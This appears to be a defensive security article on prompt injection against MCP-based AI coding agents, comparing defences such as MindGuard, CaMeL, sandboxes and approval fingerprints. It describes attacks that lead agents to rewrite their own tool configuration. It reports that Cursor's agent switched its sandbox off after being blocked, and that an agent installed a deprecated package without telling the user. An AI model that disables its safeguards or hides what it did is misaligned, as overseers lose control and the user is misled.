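| Claude Opus 5 | August | 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Coding, with an attacker that adapts and 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | A restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Operating a graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |

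These figures can't be used to rank the laboratories. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 20.0% in the comparison that includes Opus 5 and 27.0% in the one that includes Astra, so the two sets of Gray Swan attacks are not equally hard. In addition, Astra's result comes from a version with safeguards switched on.

OpenAI's own test shows a larger improvement than Gray Swan's. Astra's failure rate on indirect injections is about an eighteenth of Sol's 3.77% in OpenAI's test, but about a third of Sol's rate in Gray Swan's. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red to generate the internal test, so Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker. Even that result may be too favourable, because the attacks date from early 2026 and nobody could have tailored them to a model released in September. The card also reports 99.99% resistance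 on the instruction hierarchy, but that test covers users trying to override the host's instructions, not text from tools.

The two results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters and that repeated attempts are not independent. At a 17.8% success rate per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

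TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. According to OpenAI, Gray Swan's attacks aim to steal or destroy data, compromise systems and make unauthorised payments. None of the figures separately measures requests to add an MCP server, which look much more like ordinary project work than those attacks do.

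If a rate of 0.2% applied to the comment on issue 12, and 1,000 developers' agents read it, on average two of them would try to add the server. The label can also get lost on the way to the model. Vaughan's *Context Privilege Escalation* summarises an attack from Li and colleagues' study in which a tool result imitated the tags that the coding agent Cline uses to save its memory. Cline saved the text and later loaded it as part of its standing instructions.

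### Scanning descriptions, results and decisions

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes several scanners that look for an attack before the model acts. MCP-Scan reads a host's configuration and tool descriptions before anything runs and looks for poisoned or changed descriptions. MCIP-Guardian records who sent what information to whom, and a trained model judges whether the next tool call fits that context.

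MCP-Scan would find nothing wrong in the example, because GitHub's server has an honest description and the configuration file hasn't changed yet. Signing the description, one of the defences that Gaire and colleagues survey, would not help either, because a signature can show who published the description but doesn't cover a comment the server returns later.

A filter on tool results has a better chance. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe DataFilter, a separate model that reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then removes malicious instructions while keeping the information the task needs. It might delete the request for a server and keep the rest of the discussion. But it could mistake the server for part of the fix, especially if the comment says the server is needed to reproduce the bug. Users can also write their own filters. According to Vaughan, Codex 0.151.0, released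 in August 2026, lets a user's script inspect or replace an MCP result before the model reads it. A script that searches for `mcp.json` would catch this comment but could miss one that describes the file without naming it.

MindGuard examines the model's decision instead of the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, some of whom also worked on MCPTox, designed it to detect description poisoning. It uses attention, a set of weights that a language model computes for each word it writes and that indicate how strongly it draws on each earlier part of its context. When the model produces a tool call, MindGuard does the following:

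1. It locates the user's request, each tool's description and the new call in the model's context.
2. It discards words that attract high attention whatever their meaning.
3. It adds up the squares of the remaining weights between the call and each source, and uses the sum as a measure of that source's influence.
4. It computes a score for every tool the model did not call.

The score is:

influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

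MindGuard flags the call if any score exceeds a chosen threshold. In a shadowing attack, a calculator's description might strongly influence who the model sends an email to. The calculator would then get a high score even though the model never called it.

The researchers tested MindGuard on attacks from MCPTox. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8b with reasoning, which had followed a poisoned description in 289 cases.

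| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms, poisoned description present but without effect | False alarms, no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The third column makes MindGuard look more troublesome than it is, since most users would want to know about a poisoned description even if the model ignored it. The last column matters more in daily use. If one tool call in 10,000 is poisoned, the strictest threshold would produce about 40 false alarms per 10,000 calls and, on average, slightly less than one correct alarm. About 98% of the alarms would be false, so users would soon learn to dismiss them.

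The paper's main result is an average precision of 94% to 99%. That figure summarises performance across all thresholds, so it isn't the share of attacks that MindGuard would catch at any one setting. The tests covered only small models, with up to about 14 billion parameters.

MindGuard has to read the model's attention weights. A host can't do this if it reaches a proprietary model over the internet, so the model's provider would have to run the check. An attacker might also find wording that changes the model's decision without drawing much of its attention. The researchers argue that this would be difficult but acknowledge that they have no proof.

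In the example, MindGuard would probably miss the attack, because it scores only tool descriptions as possible sources of an attack, and the comment arrives in a tool result. It does measure the influence of tool results, but a high value is normal when the user has asked for a fix based on an issue.

Anthropic's "auto mode" combines a scan of what the model reads with a classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen. The Space Lab reports that in a browser test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. Such a classifier is well placed to stop the edit to `mcp.json` because it can check the edit itself without having to recognise the comment as malicious. It can still misjudge who asked for the edit, as automatic reviewers did in He and colleagues' subagent attacks.

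### Planning before reading: CaMeL

The strictest form of the rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a pattern proposed by Willison, which divides the work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe it, CaMeL works as follows:

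1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program for the whole task before any tool has returned anything.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and carries the label over to anything computed from that value.
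5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, a policy might require an email's recipient to come from the user.

For the request about issue 12, the program might look like this:

```python
issue = read_issue(12)
path = quarantined("Which file contains the bug?", issue)
old_text = read_file(path)
new_text = quarantined("Fix the bug.", issue, old_text)
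write_file(path, new_text)
```

The comment can't add a step to this program, because the program was complete before any model read the comment. If the user had asked only for a summary of the issue, the program would not call `write_file`, and the attack would fail whatever the comment contained.

A request for a bug fix is harder to protect, because the program has to write to a file that the user didn't name. If the comment leads the quarantined model to identify `mcp.json` as the file with the bug, the last line writes the attacker's entry there as planned. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so the security policy has to. A policy that accepts file names only from the user would stop the attack, but also the legitimate fix. The interpreter could instead let an issue determine which source file to change, but never let it select a settings file. Even then, `new_text` depends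 on the stranger's words and could contain malicious code, so somebody would still have to review it.

CaMeL also doesn't protect against description poisoning, because the privileged model reads tool descriptions as trusted text. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a poisoned description leads this model to write the attacker's address into its program. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the user, and the policy on recipients lets it through. CaMeL therefore depends on the host following the MCP specification's advice on descriptions. The host would have to keep descriptions from untrusted servers away from the privileged model, either by doing without those servers' tools or by writing its own descriptions of the tools.

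### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* states that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted injections, while keeping task performance comparable. Later measurements show a larger loss of task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks.

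| CaMeL's security policies | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Planning before reading stopped more than 99% of the attacks on its own. Turning on the policies stopped the rest, but CaMeL then failed almost half of the tasks it had been completing. These estimates are rough because they come from only 16 tasks, but Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from other researchers, who found that CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 tasks involving Slack.

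The policies' benefits look too small to justify their drawbacks in this table, partly because the benchmark favours the version without them. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so the plan alone was enough to block the attack. A coding agent writes files in nearly every task, so most attempts to rewrite its configuration resemble the remaining third, where the plan alone is not enough.

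Planning in advance can also make agents less successful at some tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial maintenance and operations tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing any. The researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool description, and a host would have to do the same for many MCP tools.

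The same study found a way around CaMeL when several agents work together. One agent read a database of job applicants in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The main agent never acted on the instruction, but it included a summary of the data in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send notifications. The third agent treated the whole request, including the summary, as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The subagent attacks on coding agents also worked because agents lost track of where text had come from.

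Their solution, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data in each request to another agent. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without either defense, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, have succeeded against every leading model tested.

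The protection also depends on the interpreter being correct. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into text, the result could count as trusted. They built their own interpreter, with computer-checked proofs that labels carry over correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted version of Python with a simpler language designed for security, because features inherited from Python make programs hard to check in advance.

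### When the user wants the agent to follow a document

The main objection to treating tool results as untrusted is that developers often want an agent to follow instructions it reads, such as a set-up guide or the steps in an issue. In Intezer's published attack on Kiro, the developer had told the agent to follow the page's instructions. A rule that tool results must never determine an action would prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

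Three of the banking tasks raise this problem because the agent has to read a file and act on it. In a task that involved following a file's instructions exactly, CaMeL with its policies off wrote a program that called whichever tool each instruction required. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL's design requires, but it let the file's author use every tool. If the developer in the example had said "do what the comments on issue 12 ask", a program like this would add the server.

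One response is to let the privileged model make exceptions before it reads anything. Garby and colleagues' agent can "endorse" a value by declaring in its program that a particular file may supply, say, the amount of a payment. Anyone checking the program can see the exception, and text in the file can't create a new one. With endorsement, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs instead of 30 on one model, and 31 instead of 26 on another. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

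A system that tracks only where data came from can prevent those two attacks only by refusing to act on the contents of any untrusted file, as Garby and colleagues' agent does without endorsement. That also blocks the payments the user wants. The system can't distinguish these from the attacks, because the malicious instruction came from the file the user had chosen. CaMeL's designers say it isn't meant to stop such attacks. Garby and colleagues report that four independently built systems were left with much the same few cases, and conclude that this is a limit of the method.

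Another option is to ask the user whenever a policy would block an action. This recovers the lost tasks but relies on user approval again, and people stop reading prompts that appear often. It works best when few actions need a prompt, and a policy based on where data came from can help reduce the number. For example, an agent following a set-up guide could create source files without asking and pause only when the guide's text determines which program the host will start.

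The objection therefore rules out a blanket ban on following documents, but it doesn't justify letting a document change the agent's tools. A developer who asks for help with a set-up guide has agreed to the steps needed for that project, but hasn't clearly agreed to let the guide's author choose a program that starts in every later session. If the project really needs the server, answering one question takes the developer a few seconds. A host that tracks origins could also show in the prompt that the command came from a stranger's comment rather than the project's maintainers, which the developer couldn't tell from the command alone.

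## 2025 to 2026: protecting the configuration itself

A host can stop an attacker's text from changing an agent's tools even when the model acts on it. Suppose the model acts on the stranger's comment on issue 12 and tries to add `test-runner` to `mcp.json`. The host can block the write or refuse to run the command it adds. Neither step depends on the model recognising the attack. In the Embrace The Red post on the Copilot flaw, Rehberger recommends that every security review of an agent check whether the agent can change its own security settings.

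### Protected paths

Protected paths restrict tool calls that would change configuration files. Before the host writes to a file, it compares the file's location with a list of sensitive files and folders. If it finds a match, it refuses the write or asks the user. The host has to make this check in every mode. Kiro's first fix applied only in Supervised mode, which left the default mode open to the same attack.

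The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex protects its configuration. In its normal mode, the agent can write anywhere in the project folder except in the subfolders `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`, the last of which holds Codex's settings for the project. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too.

The rules for `.codex` and `.agents` apply only if the folder already exists. Unless Codex has another check, an injected agent could create a `.codex` folder in a project that lacks one. The CVE record for CurXecute describes the same gap in Cursor. Codex also doesn't protect a project's `AGENTS.md` by default, according to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), though users can add it to the list. Codex enforces none of these protections in full-access mode, which removes the sandbox and the approval prompts.

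Since September 2025, VS Code has required confirmation before its agent edits sensitive files. GitHub also made the editor require confirmation before the agent reads files outside the project.

GitHub's security assessment also found an error that can affect any list of names, in which the host interprets a name differently from the software that will act on it. VS Code let the agent contact a list of trusted websites without asking, but it checked each address by searching for a pattern instead of splitting the address into its parts. An attacker's site could pass as GitHub's by including GitHub's name later in the address. Cursor's check on `mcp.json` failed in a similar way because it treated the same name with a capital letter as a different file.

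Even a correct check in the host's file editor doesn't stop a terminal command, a build script or another company's agent from writing to the same files.

### Sandboxes enforced by the operating system

An operating-system sandbox protects the same boundary at a lower level. The host specifies which folders the agent's commands may change, and the operating system blocks their writes anywhere else. The limits also apply to programs that those commands start, so a build script can't edit the user's settings if the command that launched it couldn't.

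Codex uses the sandboxing built into macOS and equivalent tools on Linux and Windows. By default, the agent's commands can change only the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Codex's settings for the whole machine, in `~/.codex/config.toml`, are normally outside those folders. Settings inside the project still need protected paths, because the agent has to write to the project folder to do its work.

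OpenAI defines the sandbox as applying to commands the model generates. A server that Codex starts from its configuration file is not such a command, so the sandbox does not remove the need to check what the file already contains.

The agent must also be unable to turn the sandbox off. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test by Forever Security in which a web page hid a command for Cursor's agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

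GitHub recommends going further and running the agent in a container or a cloud virtual machine. OpenAI warns that a malicious project in a container can still steal whatever is inside, including the user's Codex credentials, if Codex runs there with full access. OpenAI's example container also keeps Codex's configuration on persistent storage, so a poisoned server entry could survive a rebuild, the step many people would take to get a clean start.

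### Did Codex's sandbox fail in the Downloads folder?

OpenAI's documented defaults should prevent a prompt-injected agent from rewriting Codex's machine-wide settings by itself, but Codex rewrote them in Forever Security's reproduction of the October 2026 `AGENTS.md` attack.

Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which usually includes Downloads. If the user has trusted the folder and chosen the normal mode instead, Codex still has to ask before it writes outside the folder or uses the network. The attack did both when it changed a file in the user's home folder and installed a package from npm. Either somebody or something approved those steps, the protections were off, or the attack got around them.

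Help Net Security, Clubic and VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) all report the settings change without giving Codex's mode or mentioning an approval. David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) reports that the attacker's file told Codex to start a second Codex session with approvals and sandbox switched off. The new server's command also used a macOS feature that starts programs as separate jobs, which kept the installation outside Codex's control. The attacker would have had little reason to include either step if they expected the first session to have no protections.

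The second session may also explain how the attack finished within one task, since Codex would read the new server entry when that session started. But Codex had already changed the settings file by then, so the second session doesn't explain how it was able to do that. A program started from inside the sandbox would also inherit the sandbox's limits, whatever options the attacker chose.

Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that agents in the Downloads research had bypassed their safeguards without asking permission. This suggests that no user approved the write. But the statement doesn't specify which agent or safeguard Weizman meant, so it doesn't show whether Codex's sandbox was on when Codex edited the file.

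The case therefore shows that configuration rewriting is possible in Codex, but it doesn't prove a hole in the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex allows the write in full-access mode, after the user approves it, or after approval by a second model that reviews requests. A more informative test would run the attacker's file in the normal sandbox with approval prompts disabled. Codex supports this combination, and it would rule out approval as the explanation for any change to the settings.

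### Approval before a server starts

If a write to the configuration file succeeds, the host can still refuse to run the new command. GitHub's list of changes to VS Code includes a dialog that the user must accept before the editor starts an MCP server, and that blocks the rest of the window until then. In CurXecute, such a dialog would have given the user a chance to respond before the command ran.

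The dialog helps only if the host waits for the user's answer and shows what will run. Kiro's pop-up in early 2026 failed because Kiro reloaded the file regardless of what the user chose. Even a correct dialog doesn't protect settings that don't start a server, such as Amp's list of permitted commands or the address Claude Code sends its requests to.

The user's approval also has to apply to one particular command. MCPoison worked because Cursor tied approval to a server's name. The host can instead store a fingerprint, a short value that a mathematical function produces from the whole entry. In practice, any change to the entry gives a different value. Before starting a server, the host would do something like this:

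```python
current = fingerprint(command, args, env, working_folder)
if current not in approved_fingerprints:
    ask_user(command, args, env, working_folder)
```

If the user has approved `echo hello` and someone changes it to `echo goodbye`, the fingerprints differ and the host asks for approval again. The fingerprint should include the environment variables because they can change which program a command starts. Datadog showed this with Claude Code, which ran a project's script instead of Git. But environment variables often contain access keys, so replacing an expired key would trigger a new prompt. A host could avoid this by leaving out the values of variables known to hold only keys.

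The approved fingerprints must be stored where neither the repository nor the agent can write. Otherwise an attacker could add a new fingerprint along with the new command, much as a repository could approve its own servers in Claude Code.

A fingerprint of the entry also doesn't cover the program that the entry runs or connects to. Many entries use `npx`, which downloads and runs a package from npm. If the entry doesn't specify a version, the package can change while the command stays the same, as could have happened to users of `postmark-mcp`. A remote server or a script in the project folder can also change while the entry stays the same.

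Pinning a version, so that the entry requests one exact release, narrows this gap only if the software checks that it received that release. In Plugin4Shell, a flaw from September 2026, nothing verified the pinned versions. A reliable check would compare the downloaded code with a stored fingerprint before running it.

Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports four serious vulnerabilities that Glow Labs, a security research group, found in archived MCP servers. One, in a server that controls a web browser, lets an injected agent start any program on the machine. The user has approved web browsing, and no fix is coming. A fingerprint check would not catch the flaw, because the server's entry never changes.

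### Lists that administrators manage

An organisation can decide which servers are allowed instead of leaving the choice to individual developers. Its administrators list the permitted servers in a file or service that ordinary users can't change, and the host starts only those. Like a start-up dialog, the list controls which servers can start, but a hurried developer can't bypass it with a click.

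VS Code lets organisations switch off MCP, tools from extensions or agent mode. In OpenAI's Codex, centrally managed requirements override a user's own rules for automatic review, and administrators can restrict who or what reviews approval requests. A list of permitted servers should identify each server by its full command or address, because an attacker can reuse a permitted name, as in MCPoison.

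Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, and agents are poor at choosing servers for it. Glow Labs examined coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data rather than from the user. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that its owner had deprecated it, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Because the sample included only sessions with abandoned servers, the 98% doesn't show how often agents choose badly.

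A managed list would have blocked these installations if an administrator had left the old packages off it. But an organisation that approved the packages while their owners still maintained them would have had to notice when that maintenance stopped. The packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, so many organisations may not have noticed.

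The managed settings need protection too. In April 2026, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) recorded CVE-2026-35603, a flaw in the Windows version of Claude Code. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-35603*, Claude Code loaded system-wide settings from a folder without checking who owned it or who could write to it. Windows lets ordinary users create folders in that location, so one user of a shared computer could create the folder and supply settings that Claude Code loaded for everyone else.

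Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.75. OSV's *Claude Code* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.3, or 5.4 under the newer version of the scoring system. The attack required a shared machine and a second user to start Claude Code, so it threatened few home users. It was more serious for organisations that rely on managed settings, because the host gives those settings priority over the user's own. An injected agent normally has an ordinary user's rights, so Windows would not have stopped it from writing to that folder either.

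### Signed tool definitions

Signed definitions add protection at an earlier point, where a server's text enters the model's context. ETDI (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), an MCP extension proposed in 2025, combines digital signatures with version numbers. The provider signs each version of a tool's definition with a secret key. The host checks the signature with the matching public key and records the version the user approved. If the definition changes, the host asks the user to approve it again.

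This would stop an impostor from offering a tool under a known provider's name and would reveal a rug pull, but a provider could still sign a malicious description from the start. The calculator tool from April 2025 would have passed if its author had signed it and the user had accepted the author's key.

A valid signature on a tool's definition doesn't cover the program behind the tool, which is probably what changed in `postmark-mcp`. It also doesn't cover the text that a legitimate tool returns, so it adds little protection against the attacks on Cursor and Kiro. Signatures require providers to manage keys and hosts to decide which keys to accept, and a user who installs a small developer's server may have no basis for that decision.

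### Alerts on settings changes

Monitoring can reveal that an attacker has crossed a security boundary, but it doesn't prevent the crossing. Security software records the contents of settings files and raises an alert when they change. NVIDIA recommends monitoring `AGENTS.md` this way and using software that prevents unauthorised changes to it.

The alert should depend on the change itself, not on whether the new contents match known malware. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json` file in a project presented as a coding challenge. When a developer opened the folder in an editor such as VS Code, the file led to code being downloaded from the internet and run. Antivirus engines did not detect the file for several days after its first submission to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. An analyst later confirmed it was malicious and linked it to a known group of attackers.

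Ordinary monitoring can also miss a new MCP server because each step looks routine. According to Help Net Security, endpoint security software detects a trusted program installing a public package, software inventories don't register an application, and dependency scanners find no entry for the server. The agent's own logs can fill some of this gap by linking a change in a settings file to the request that caused it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company keeps such logs of its own use of Codex so that staff can reconstruct what an agent did.

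After a suspected attack, VPNLab advises users without such software to check Codex's `config.toml` for unfamiliar MCP servers or a changed model address, and a project's Claude Code settings for an unexpected model address. They must remove these settings by hand and replace any login tokens that may have leaked.

An alert usually comes too late to prevent the first command, but it can still prevent it from running again at later starts. A security product can act earlier by using hooks that run before each tool call, which many hosts already support. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow told Help Net Security that this "works today" without changes by the hosts' makers. The settings that define those hooks then also need protection from the agent.

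### The cost of asking

Most of these controls sometimes need a person's decision, and people stop reading prompts that appear all day, a problem called approval fatigue. GitHub acknowledges this problem in VS Code, where some standard tools run without confirmation because asking about every call would be tedious. Michael Stepankin, GitHub's tester, hoped that better models would eventually need fewer confirmations, but The Stack quoted him as writing that users must watch the model's actions carefully for now.

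A workspace trust prompt can lose its value when developers have to accept it to use the agent. VS Code disables Copilot Chat in restricted mode, which applies to folders the user doesn't trust. "Everyone just hits 'Trust'", Weizman told Help Net Security. Anthropic and Microsoft had just declined Forever's reports that a project could read files elsewhere on the disk, and both cited the trust prompt.

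An attacker may be able to reduce the number of approval prompts further. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack through the names of files in a project. Adding more files reduced the number of actions the victim had to approve by mistake. The vendor again relied on workspace trust and planned no fix.

Limiting prompts to changes in settings would make them rare enough for developers to read. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day for 230 working days answers 11,500 a year. If that developer's tool settings change once a month, a host that prompted only for those changes would show 12 a year. With so few prompts, each one could also show the full command and where it came from.

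A host can also refuse an action instead of asking about it. Users can run Codex in its normal sandbox with prompts disabled, or use OpenAI's detailed approval rules to reject some kinds of request automatically and still be asked about others. Tasks that legitimately need something outside the sandbox can then fail. Full-access mode avoids both the prompts and these failures but removes the protection.

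Codex can pass approval requests to a second model instead of the user. This reviewer looks for several kinds of harm, including lasting damage to security, which should cover a malicious server entry. If the review fails or times out, Codex doesn't carry out the action. But He and colleagues showed that such a reviewer can mistake an attacker's request for the user's, so it shouldn't be the only check on a change to the agent's tools.

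OpenAI lets its staff approve a single action or save an approval for that type of action, which cuts repeated questions about harmless work. However, tests by Yang and colleagues showed that text in a repository can lead an agent to propose an approval rule that is far too broad. For changes to server entries, the time saved is too small to justify that risk.

Developers would face brief interruptions. When they ask an agent to set up an MCP server, the host would have to stop to show them the command, and a team that shares settings through a repository would see a prompt whenever someone changed a server. The prompts are also weaker protection when the user expects them. A developer who has just asked for a GitHub server will probably approve one, even if the agent has chosen an abandoned package.

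The table assumes that each control works as intended and that users refuse a malicious request when the host shows it to them.

| Control | Injected agent adds or changes a server | Injected agent loosens its approval rules | Repository adds or changes a server | Server changes its tool description | Program changes behind the same command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected paths in every mode | Stops it | Stops it if the list includes the rules | No | No | No |
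| Operating-system sandbox | Stops it for settings outside the agent's writable area | Stops it for settings outside that area | No | No | No |
| No automatic start | Stops a new server | No | Stops a new server | No | No |
| Approval tied to a fingerprint | Stops it | No | Stops it | No, unless the host also fingerprints descriptions | Only if the fingerprint covers the program |
| Administrator-managed list | Stops servers not on the list | Only if administrators also control the rules | Stops servers not on the list | No | Only if the list fixes a version and the host verifies it |
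| Signed tool definitions | No | No | No | Reveals the change | No |
| Alerts on settings changes | Reveals it afterwards | Reveals it afterwards | Reveals it if the software watches project folders | No | No |
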